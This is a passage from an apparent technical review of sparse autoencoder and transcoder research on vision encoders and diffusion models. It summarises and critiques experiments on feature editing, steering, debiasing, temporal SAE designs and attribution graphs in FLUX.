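In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of edits over all of ImageNet. Their SAE, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and covers every token in the second-to-last layer of a CLIP image encoder. For each class, they identified the features that were activated by the most patches, then either removed those features or kept only those.

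CLIP classified 68.3% of the images correctly with its original activations and 64.8% with the SAE's reconstructions. With every feature removed, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Removing a class's most frequent features lowered accuracy sharply. Removing the same number of random features, or of the features that fired most often across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number was large. A feature can therefore fire often but contribute little to telling classes apart.

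Accuracy also rose as they kept more of a class's own features, but this half of the experiment is less convincing. They apparently chose which features to keep based on the image's correct class, so the edit itself removed evidence for wrong answers.

### What changes when CLIP is adapted to a task

Lim and colleagues used the same features to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task without changing CLIP's weights. MaPLe adds a few tokens to the image and text encoders and trains only those tokens on a small number of examples. The adapted model might recognise concepts that CLIP had missed, or connect concepts CLIP already recognised to different classes.

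They compared each class's most frequent features before and after adaptation. The results for the classes used in training included:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Features frequent both times | Frequent only before | Frequent only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56% | 88% | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 53% | 75% | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Satellite images | 43% | 73% | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

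For flowers, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points while the features barely changed. In most of the 11 datasets, adaptation seems to have worked by connecting existing features to the right classes. The satellite images, which look least like CLIP's usual photographs, are the clear exception, and textures fall in between. On satellite classes left out of training, accuracy fell from 62% to 56%, so the new connections did not carry over to them.

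The remapping probably happens partly through the text encoder, because MaPLe's text tokens directly change the class-name vectors that CLIP compares with the image. The comparison could also miss new concepts, because the SAE learned its dictionary from the unadapted model and can only encode adapted activations with old features. As a partial check, Lim and colleagues repeated the masking experiments with SAEs trained on each model and found that the original SAE transferred well.

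### How far one feature can move CLIP's output

Joseph and colleagues measured what each feature could do to CLIP's output on its own. They compared an image's vector with the text vectors of 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. Then they set one feature to a fixed strength on all patches and computed the probabilities again. The feature's steerability is

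S = average over images of [(p′₁ − p₁)² + (p′₂ − p₂)² + …]

where p₁ and p′₁ are the first word's probabilities before and after the edit, and so on for the other words. Suppose every word starts near zero. If the edit moves all the probability to "dragon", S is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over four words, S is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and for *n* words it is 1/*n*. A high score therefore means that the feature pushes CLIP towards only a few words.

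Layer 11 had 1,322 features that scored above 0.10, out of 12,000 tested. A score of 0.10 corresponds to an even spread over ten words. About 100 features moved nearly all the probability to a single word.

The score does not depend on what the words mean, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as high as one that promoted two synonyms equally. A coherent feature can also score low if the vocabulary lacks a word for it. One feature spread its effect over words including "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", and Joseph and colleagues suspect that its true concept was not in the vocabulary.

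The features were also set to a strength of 150, because higher values had no further effect. Edits this strong may produce activations unlike any that the model produces in normal use. Steerability therefore measures a direction's maximum effect, and a feature that contributes modestly to thousands of ordinary predictions might score poorly.

Steering a 25% sample of the SAE's features reached about 11% of the vocabulary, or 550 words, compared with 1%, or 50 words, for a 25% sample of neurons. But the layer has 49,152 features and only 768 neurons, so the samples contained about 12,300 features and 192 neurons. Steering therefore reached one word for every 22 features and one for every four neurons. The share of steerable units was similar for both, so the SAE's advantage comes from having more units.

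### Removing hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues then used edits to stop CLIP from relying on misleading cues in two datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and hair colour can mislead a model that classifies them by gender. Waterbirds contains pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which can mislead a model that classifies the birds.

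To remove hair colour, they looked for features with a higher average coefficient on blond people than on others, and set these features to zero in one layer. A validation set determined how large the difference had to be. Under a strict rule, they chose the threshold that gave the best overall accuracy and the best accuracy on the worst group, such as one combination of gender and hair colour. A relaxed rule let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4% if the worst group improved. The accuracies on the worst group, for the best layer in each case, were:

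| Set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |
| Selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Random SAE features | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |

The selected features did better than both controls in every column. On CelebA, the relaxed edit also raised overall accuracy, from 92.8% to 94.7%. But the strict edit's gains are small. The CelebA percentages fit a worst group of 180 photographs, which would mean the strict edit corrected six and the relaxed edit 16. The SAE results are also the best of several SAEs per layer, whereas there was only one set of neurons to choose from.

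Even at 36.6%, CLIP's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group is below the 50% that guessing would give, so the background still misled it on most of that group. Removing backgrounds worked best in layers 2 and 5, compared with layers 7 to 9 for hair colour. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse property such as a background becomes entangled with other features in later layers.

### Misleading text written on images

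CLIP learned from captioned images, many of which contain writing. As a result, writing "tiger" on a picture of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. This is called a typographic attack. Lim and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that fires on the written word "MILK", so at least some of the relevant features are easy to recognise.

Joseph and colleagues added text to images from 100 ImageNet classes and selected the features that fired more strongly as a result. They also included features with similar atoms, which gave 495 features in all, or about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them to zero lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The main comparison was with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token that goes before each class name in the text encoder. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images was:

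| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The paper describes its defence as state of the art, but the defence alone beat Defense-Prefix on only one of the three sets, by one percentage point. Combining the two is more impressive, at least on the third set. They are easy to combine because the paper's defence changes the image encoder, while Defense-Prefix changes only the input to the text encoder. A model with this edit would presumably be worse at using accurate text, such as the label on a bottle, and the ImageNet test would mostly not detect this.

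### Training a new classifier on the features

Instead of removing misleading features, one can train a new classifier on all of them. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either an encoder's original whole-image vectors or their SAE coefficients. They then tested the classifiers on images that differ from the training data but have the same class labels. Each cell gives the accuracy with the original vectors, followed by the accuracy with SAE features:

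| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2% → 83.8% | 79.7% → 81.9% | 80.1% → 78.3% |
| New photographs | 75.0% → 75.5% | 70.2% → 72.5% | 68.6% → 66.4% |
| Sketches | 62.2% → 63.4% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 28.8% → 25.4% |
| Hard photographs | 58.2% → 61.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 5.0% → 2.6% |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2% → 66.3% | 57.5% → 55.8% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

The table doesn't support Olson and colleagues' broad conclusion that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar images. Accuracy improved in seven of the 15 comparisons, and the largest change was a loss of nearly nine points for DINOv2 on artistic renditions. The SAE was trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, so its dictionary may lack features for paintings and cartoons.

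The SAE gives the linear classifier eight times as many inputs, which could by itself explain some of the gains. But an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original vectors, so sparsity seems to matter. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the baseline.

They also looked for features for broader categories than the ImageNet classes. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category that includes every class the feature fires on, then computed the share of that category's classes it fires on. In one late layer of DINOv2, 90 features fired on several classes and covered their category completely. These included features for whales, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. No original neuron in any layer scored above 0.75, but dense neurons have little chance of scoring well on this test because they respond to some extent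 to almost every class.

These results show that the features contain useful information about classes, but they don't show that the original model uses that information, because the classifier is new and learned its own weights for the features.

### Changing what LLaVA describes

Pach and colleagues showed that editing a single feature in the CLIP image encoder of LLaVA, a multimodal language model, can insert a concept into its text answers or suppress one, with no other change to the model. Unlike a CLIP classifier, LLaVA passes the edited activations through a projector and a whole language model before it answers, so the edit must still affect the concept as intended after many layers of processing.

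The experiment complements their features' high MonoSemanticity scores, which depend only on which images activate a feature. However, the experiment doesn't measure how often a high-scoring feature has the expected effect. The best available rates come from Zhao and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL, where the best single feature inserted concepts more often than it suppressed them. Suppression may be harder because several features can represent the same concept, and removing one leaves the rest.

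### Whether activation and editing agree

A change in a label or description still doesn't identify the visual property that changed. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore turn edited activations back into images. Their motivating example is a pair of features that fire on nearly the same birds in the same places, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The method works as follows:

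1. Multiply a feature's coefficient by a number such as 0 or 4 on the patches where it is most active, leaving the other patches unchanged.
2. Run the edited tokens through the rest of the encoder.
3. Turn the result into an image, using a decoder trained to reconstruct images from the encoder's patch tokens.
4. Compare the images with the feature lowered and raised.

The top images for one feature all showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Raising the feature's value turned the tail white.

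To test whether such images help in general, Gu and colleagues selected 1,000 features per dataset and encoder. For each feature they found five pairs of images that were similar overall but activated it very differently. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, studied evidence about the feature and predicted which image in each pair activated it more. With features from DINOv3, its accuracy was:

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
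|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and edits | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Edits helped a little with birds and cars, where many images look alike, but made predictions worse on ImageNet. Images with low activations helped much more and are far easier to obtain, so adding them is the obvious first step for anyone naming features.

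Gu and colleagues also checked whether an edit that raises a feature produces an image that activates it more, by putting the edited images back through the encoder and the SAE. For patch features, the coefficient moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of edits, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The remaining mismatches do not necessarily reflect a problem with the feature, because the image decoder may fail to render the change or the SAE's encoder may fail to detect it.

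For features of the CLS token, the figure was 87.0%, but the edit was indirect. The image decoder accepts only patch tokens, so Gu and colleagues could not edit a CLS feature's coefficient and view the result. Instead, they calculated which active patch features most influenced the CLS feature and changed the patches along a combination of those features' atoms. The higher figure shows that they could find patch edits that reliably change a CLS feature, not that CLS features behave more consistently than patch features when edited directly.

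The same patch feature had the most influence on each of three CLS features of birds. It is an "Elsewhere" feature, like those in DINOv2, and fires more strongly on the background than on the bird.

The experiment also shows that a large internal response to an edit can be misleading, because it may come from an out-of-distribution activation that matches no real image. The simplest way to raise a CLS feature is to push the patches along its gradient, the direction that increases it fastest. At one strength, this raised the feature by 343 inside the network. But after the researchers decoded the image and encoded it again, the feature was 19 lower than without the edit, and the image had visibly broken down. An edit of the same size along the atoms of 256 patch features raised it by 100 inside the network and by 34 in the re-encoded image. The same risk arises when steerability tests set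 a feature to 150.

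## Features of diffusion models across layers and denoising steps

A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, so with 50 steps it produces 50 activations at each layer and position. A feature's direction may not mean the same thing at every step. Adding a "dog" direction at an early step might put a dog in the picture, while adding it near the end might only change the texture of something already there.

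Activations also change for reasons unrelated to the image's content. Suppose the value along a feature's direction equals a concept's strength when the image is nearly finished, but equals that strength plus 3 when the image is mostly noise. If the feature fires whenever this value exceeds 0.5, it would fire on every mostly noisy image, even when the concept is absent.

A diffusion model recomputes the activations for the whole image at each denoising step. Language models have no direct counterpart to this. They also run repeatedly when they generate text, but each run adds a new token and leaves the activations of earlier tokens unchanged.

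Many image generators also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerate the difference:

output = empty-prompt output + w × (prompt output − empty-prompt output)

This technique, classifier-free guidance, affects how one should edit features. With w = 7.5, adding a small amount δ to both outputs changes the result by δ. Adding δ only to the output with the prompt changes the result by 7.5δ, and also subtracting δ from the output without the prompt changes it by 14δ. The results of Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) in *One-Step is Enough* are consistent with this. In the image generator SDXL, a tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when they added it in both runs, and worked best when they added it in one and subtracted it in the other.

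### Which blocks compose the scene and which set its style

Surkov and colleagues mostly studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in a single step. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 groups of transformer layers, called blocks. The researchers switched off each block in turn and chose the four whose removal changed the image most. They trained TopK SAEs with 5,120 features on each chosen block's update (its output minus its input) at every position of a 16 × 16 grid.

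In the order in which the network runs them, the blocks are:

- down.2.1, which composes the scene. Turning off its features removes or replaces whole elements, such as a string of lights or a suit.
- mid.0, whose role is unclear. Its features fire in consistent places, such as the left side of faces, but editing them changes little.
- up.0.0, which adds local details such as buttons and collars. Its features work mainly where they fit the surroundings.
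- up.0.1, which sets colour, texture and lighting.

Users of SDXL already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block. SAEs made it possible to measure the difference. Images generated from an empty prompt with only one feature active in up.0.1 had an average CLIP similarity of 0.20 to the word "texture", compared with 0.18 for photographs of real textures and 0.13 for random images.

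Edits to up.0.1 are also more local. At one strength, they changed pixels 4.7 times as much on one side of the boundary of the feature's active area as on the other, compared with 1.3 times for down.2.1. (The paper's table puts the larger change outside the active area, but its text and example images put it inside, so the table's labels are probably swapped.)

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench to compare features with other ways of editing images. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny with the same description, and generates both images from the same noise. The researchers identify the features that differ most between the two animals, then add the pig's features and subtract the bunny's while the model generates the bunny. SAE features brought the image closer to the new prompt than neurons did, for the same amount of change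 to the image, in eight of nine types of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere in the image.

A simpler method, transferring the activations directly without an SAE, was also highly effective. The SAE edits approached its results as the number of features grew. The main advantage of features is therefore that they make it possible to transfer only part of the difference between two images.

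The features selected in the benchmark mostly match the roles of the blocks. Edits to colour, material, background and style mainly used features from up.0.1, while other edits mainly used features from up.0.0. Few selected features came from down.2.1, despite its strong effect on composition, probably because paired images start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their composition barely differs.

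### When layout and style become fixed

SDXL Turbo composes the scene in an early block and sets the style in a late one. In a model with many denoising steps, a similar order appears across the steps. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps. To name the features, they generated 40,000 images and had vision models outline and label the objects. A feature received an object's label if the area where the feature was active and the object's area had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5.

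They then used the features to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear in the finished image. At the first step, the predicted and actual areas had an average IoU of about 0.26 in the U-Net's middle block, even though the model's estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable yet. By the middle step, accuracy had nearly levelled off. Some of the early overlap may come from typical layouts, since the main object is often near the centre.

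Edits provide better evidence about when the layout is still open. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They tested ten objects, such as a bee, a book and a dog. In a second experiment, they added a feature for a cartoon look, paintings or beach scenery across the whole image. The results were:

| Stage of the edit | Object in the intended quarter | Image moved towards the intended style | Average gain in similarity to the style |
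|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

The success rate expected by chance is 25% for the quarter. For style, any increase in CLIP similarity counted as a success, so an edit with no consistent effect would succeed about half the time. The average gains show the advantage of the middle stage more clearly. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without applying the style, while late ones changed only fine texture.

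The layout edits differed in strength as well as timing, with a strength setting of 4,000 in the early stage and 400 in the middle. But the middle edits already distorted the image, so stronger ones would probably not have moved the object cleanly. For the style comparison, Tinaz and colleagues chose style features at the middle step and matched them to features at other steps by the similarity of their labels, because features from separate SAEs don't correspond to one another. A typical feature's labels were also less similar to one another at the first step. A poor match could explain part of the weak early result.

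### Four ways of handling time

The difficulty of matching features between steps has led to several SAE designs. Write hₜ for the activation at one layer and position at step *t*, zₜ for its coefficients, D for a dictionary and E for an encoder. Leaving out constant offsets, the designs are:

- One dictionary per step: hₜ ≈ Dₜzₜ, with zₜ = Eₜ(hₜ)
- One shared dictionary: hₜ ≈ Dzₜ, with zₜ = E(hₜ)
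- One dictionary with an encoder conditioned on the step: hₜ ≈ Dzₜ, with zₜ = E(hₜ × (1 + scaleₜ) + shiftₜ)
- One set of coefficients for the whole trajectory: hₜ ≈ Dₜz at every step, with z = E(h₀, h₁, h₂, …)

A separate dictionary for each denoising step can adapt fully to that step. With 20 active features, the dictionaries Tinaz and colleagues trained explained 63% of the variance in the middle block at the first step and 57% at the middle and last steps. But the features in one step's dictionary are not matched to those in another's, so a feature cannot be tracked over time.

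A shared dictionary gives each feature a single direction at all steps. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on one-step generation, but the SAEs still explained much of the variance when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps, and even when the original SDXL ran for 20. Feature coefficients were also very similar between neighbouring steps for most of the process. SAeUron, a method for erasing concepts, instead trains its shared dictionary on many steps. A feature that is active at every step may still have different effects at different steps. In SDXL, features of the style block began to affect the image at later steps than features of the composition block.

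*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) conditions the encoder on the denoising step. Before encoding, it multiplies each coordinate of the input by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, both of which depend on the step. In the noisy-image example, a shift of −3 at the noisy steps would stop the feature from firing on everything. The dictionary is the same at every step, so a feature still can't change direction.

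Huang and colleagues tested this on PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers. On validation data, conditioning reduced the average squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.944. It made almost no difference on the training data. The SAEs were not very sparse. With 5% of their 73,728 features active, they used about 3,700 features per token, which by itself makes good reconstruction easier. Huang and colleagues demonstrate editing only with examples, such as removing Rococo ornament from a building and making a boy look older. They acknowledge that specialised editing methods can produce better images.

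### One feature for the whole trajectory

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, wanted each feature to have a single coefficient for the whole generation and a direction for each step. An SAE trained on activations from different steps joined end to end has this form, but it uses much of its capacity on content that the model only carries forward. Across six activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, taken roughly ten steps apart, a linear prediction from the previous activation explained 67% of the variance, and copying the previous activation explained 57%.

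Their method, ReSAE, replaces every activation after the first with the part that the linear prediction misses:

rₜ = hₜ − (Wₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ)

It then trains one SAE on (h₀, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₅). Suppose a hat enters the picture at t = 2 with a strength of 1, and the prediction is that 90% of any value survives to the next activation. The values along the hat direction are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, but the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A feature for the hat has to fit only one non-zero number, and that number marks when the hat appeared. To recover the feature's direction in the original activations, one applies the prediction again:

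dₜ = Wₜdₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ is the feature's direction in the residual at *t*.

Most ReSAE features act mainly at one point in time, as intended. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the effect fell on a single transition between neighbouring activations, compared with 4% of the features in an SAE trained on the joined activations.

Yeung and colleagues then tested whether the features reveal when a change happened. For 290 pairs of prompts, they switched from one prompt to the other partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four points. A linear classifier had to identify the point from the change in the coefficients. All the designs used about 50 active features per trajectory:

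| Design | Correct with all features | Correct with the five best features | Variance of activations explained | Variance of residuals explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| One SAE on joined activations | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Separate SAEs for each residual | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| Shared dictionary | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Separate SAEs did best when all features were used, because each of their features belongs to one step, so knowing which features changed is enough to identify when the switch happened. But they can't follow a feature from step to step. Of the three designs that can, ReSAE identified the switch best, but it reconstructed the activations less well.

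On DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels, ReSAE also beat a conditioned SAE modelled on TIDE. A classifier using the five best features from ReSAE was right 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the conditioned SAE and 33% for guessing. But with five features, the two methods were level when the classifier couldn't use the overall size of the change.

The choice of design matters less for steering. When the designs distorted the image equally, ReSAE produced the largest change in the intended direction, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. ReSAE needs activations from the whole trajectory to compute a coefficient, so the coefficients aren't available until the image is nearly finished, although its directions can still steer the model during generation.

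### One dictionary for several blocks

A feature's identity is also lost between blocks if each block has its own dictionary. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, train one dictionary of 10,240 features for all 50 steps of SDXL and the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied in SDXL Turbo. They first rescale each block's updates to a similar size. A small adapter for each block then adjusts the update *x* before encoding:

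A(x) = x + UVx

where *U* and *V* are narrow matrices that restrict the adjustment to 16 dimensions. The encoder also adds a bias to each feature that depends on the step, with a small correction for the block. TopK keeps 20 features.

SharedSAE left 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49% for separate SAEs, and had about a quarter as many parameters. However, the separate SAEs ran in their own one-step setting, so the two percentages were measured on different activations. SharedSAE was less consistent in which features it linked to a concept. Lei and Yao searched for the ten features most specific to a concept, then repeated the search on images from different random seeds. The overlap between the two sets (shared features divided by all features in either set) was 0.53 for SharedSAE and 0.74 for the separate SAEs. Lei and Yao suggest that SharedSAE's overlap is lower because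 random differences accumulate over 50 steps.

A common dictionary made it possible to track how the representation of a concept changes through the network. Features in the composition block tended to activate early and fade, while features in the style block became more active later. The composition block remained the largest contributor for most concepts, but its share generally fell. Part of the continuity between blocks arises because the dictionary's training penalizes differences between the blocks' average coefficients. A feature that appears in two blocks therefore doesn't prove that SDXL uses the same direction in both.

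Suppressing features in all four blocks removed many objects, but sometimes another object took their place. Removing a horse could produce a person in much the same position and shape, as expected if the model fixes the layout before the details. When the method removed a green truck, the green stayed and spread into the background. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, the number of images flagged by a nudity detector fell from 59 to one. Styles such as cyberpunk and ukiyo-e were harder to remove, and using 50 features per block instead of ten only weakened them. Lei and Yao attribute this to styles being spread over many features for colour, lighting and texture.

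### Aligning features with named concepts

The SAEs described so far learn their features without labels. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, add supervision after training. Their SAE handles time by adding a learned vector for the step to each activation before encoding. They then freeze the encoder and, for each concept, such as smiling, train a linear map from the coefficients to a change in the activation:

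Δh = Mz + c

The training rewards edits that make the finished image better match a text description of the concept, as measured by CLIP, while changing little else in the image. The features with the largest weights in *M* become the features for that concept.

To measure precision, He and colleagues divide the average change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. If an edit changes a classifier's score for smiling by 4 and its scores for other attributes by 1 on average, the ratio is 4. They edited 32 photographs of faces using one feature per concept:

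| Concept | CASL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 |

The lead is large only for smiling. The ratios for the other concepts had standard deviations of about 0.6 to 1.5 across images, so differences of 0.02 to 0.13 on 32 images could easily be due to chance.

A single feature is also a weak detector of its concept. Using one feature to detect whether a face had the attribute was 66% to 76% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and 82% to 99% for 16 features. But editing more features made the edits less precise.

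These edits also provide less evidence about the SAE's dictionary than they seem to, because they change the activation along the columns of *M*, which were learned in the supervised training, rather than the SAE's own atoms. The SAE determines when and how strongly the change applies, but CLIP's output determines its direction.

### Why an SAE does not link its features

None of these methods shows how one feature leads to another. Suppose a text feature for "stop sign" fires in one layer and an image feature for red fires in a later one. An SAE can show that the two fire together, and editing the "stop sign" feature can show that the red feature depends on it. Neither shows the route between them, which usually passes through MLPs.

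An MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on the others. In a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), for example, raising *a* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if *b* = 1 but has no effect if *b* = 0. An SAE feature is usually spread over many such neurons, which makes its effect on later features hard to trace.

A transcoder avoids this by using sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. The only nonlinear step is computing whether and how strongly each feature fires. The output is then a weighted sum of atoms, as in an SAE.

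Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, published in June 2026, were the first to apply transcoders to diffusion transformers that process text and images in separate streams. Their main model was FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image in four steps. It has 19 blocks in which text and image tokens have separate MLPs and interact only through attention, followed by 38 blocks that process both together. They trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks. As in TIDE, a scale and shift adapt the input to the denoising step:

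z = ReLU(W(x × (1 + scaleₜ) + shiftₜ) + b)

MLP(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here conditioning on the denoising step mattered much more than in PixArt-α. Without it, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. At the three blocks compared, transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate, so the ability to link features did not reduce accuracy.

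### From a replacement model to a graph

Mazur and colleagues explain one feature at a time, for a particular prompt, denoising step and position. They first build a replacement model that gives the same output as FLUX on this input:

1. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add the transcoder's error back as a constant.
2. Fix the attention weights at the values they have on this input.
3. Fix the amount by which each normalisation layer divides its input.

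With these quantities and the set of active features fixed, everything between two features is linear. The contribution of an earlier feature A to a later feature B is then

contribution = z_A × (g · d_A)

where z_A is A's coefficient, d_A is its atom, and *g* is the rate at which B's value before ReLU changes as the output of A's MLP changes. The contributions of the earlier features, the transcoder errors and the original inputs, plus a constant, add up exactly to B's value before ReLU.

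For example, suppose B is an image feature for red. A text feature for "stop sign" has a coefficient of 2, and each unit adds 0.6 to B, so it contributes 1.2. A text feature for "white" has a coefficient of 1.5, and each unit subtracts 0.4, so it contributes −0.6. If everything else contributes −0.1, the total is 0.5 and B fires. Without the "stop sign" feature, the total would be −0.7 and B wouldn't fire. But removing a feature from the real model can also change the attention weights and which other features fire, so this result is a prediction that needs to be tested by editing the model's features.

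One backward pass through the replacement model gives all the contributions to B. The method then repeats the calculation for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 times, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 processor. For an image feature, the resulting graph has about 10,000 nodes because the same feature appears at many positions. Two steps make it smaller:

- Merging adds up the contributions of the same feature at all positions, which leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes. It can hide effects that cancel out, such as +1 at one position and −1 at another.
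- Pruning keeps the features that account for 80% of the influence within each stream, and then the links that account for 98% of what remains. It removes more than half of the nodes and about nine tenths of the links.

The graphs also show that the prompt's influence falls over the denoising steps. For 20 image features, sources in the text stream accounted for 90% of the total contribution at the first step and 5% at the fourth. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them in the last two never removed it. The shift was similar in FLUX.1 dev, a related model, but went only about halfway in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the image stream accounted for 64% at the last step examined.

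### Why a white stop sign comes out red

FLUX often gives objects their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another. FLUX.1 schnell produced the requested colour in only 17% of images when prompted for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate. Mazur and colleagues traced what influenced the image feature for red in block 10. Text features that activate on words such as "stop sign" and are associated with red increased its activation, while features for the requested colour reduced it. The effect of the object's name was often stronger.

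They then edited the red feature, alone or together with three of the associated text features, by multiplying the coefficients by −80. They generated 30 images for each prompt. Editing the red feature alone corrected a minority of them, while editing all four features corrected 26 to 30.

The larger edit might have worked just because it changed more features. In a further experiment, every condition with added text features changed four in total, the red feature and three others, and only the method of choosing the three varied. An annotator who didn't know the condition labelled images for eight prompts with 30 seeds each:

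| Edit | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three text features most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With the three that most often fire along with red | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With the three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

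The graph's features had no statistically significant advantage over features that often fire along with red in producing the requested colour. Their main advantage was that they destroyed fewer objects, though the gap was smaller when a vision-language model relabelled the images. Almost all of the objects they did destroy came from one prompt, a blue strawberry, where the edit failed with all 30 seeds. Red may be part of what makes a strawberry recognisable to the model.

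The results on other models favour the graph more clearly. When the unedited model showed the bias, the graph's features corrected 82% of images in FLUX.1 dev, compared with 63% for features that fire along with red. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 66% and 41%, although even the graph's features destroyed the object in a third of the images. A vision-language model did all the labelling for both.

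Edits as strong as −80 probably produce out-of-distribution activations, as in the steerability tests on CLIP. The comparison shows that the choice of features matters at this strength, but it does not show how those features act at ordinary strengths.

### What the graphs add to editing, and what they leave out

Two other blind-labelled experiments show that a graph can find features that a search by activation would miss. For baseball bats, one group of features fires on the words "baseball bat", while a second group contributes to the first but fires on related words such as "glove" and "batter". Mazur and colleagues suppressed each group in 48 images. Suppressing the related features left a bat-shaped object that was not a bat, such as a plain wooden stick, in 87.5% of images. Suppressing the "baseball bat" features did so in 27.1% and more often replaced or removed the object. Suppressing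 both groups left a recognisable object in 2.1% of images.

The second experiment tested a text feature that activates on "dog" and inhibits cat features. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 images but produced a cat in only one. Making both edits produced a cat in 13. However, the combined edit suppressed the dog features much less strongly than the suppression-only edit did. This may explain part of the difference, since milder suppression might have left more of an animal for the model to turn into a cat.

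Each graph explains the value of one feature, not a whole image, and the explanation is incomplete. For image features, the earlier features in a pruned graph account for 46% of the value before ReLU, excluding the constant. Errors account for 30%, original inputs for 12%, and the links that the method dropped for the rest. For text features, earlier features account for 84%. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows which tokens passed information to one another but not why the model attended to them. The graphs also stop at block 16 of FLUX, so they don't describe how the last three blocks with separate streams and all 38 later blocks process the edited activations before the image appears.

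Mazur and colleagues found their cases through an exploratory search in which they inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, looking at 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the edit later worked. This avoids selecting only successful edits, but it gives no estimate of how often a randomly chosen feature's graph would yield a usable explanation.

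## Erasing concepts from image generators

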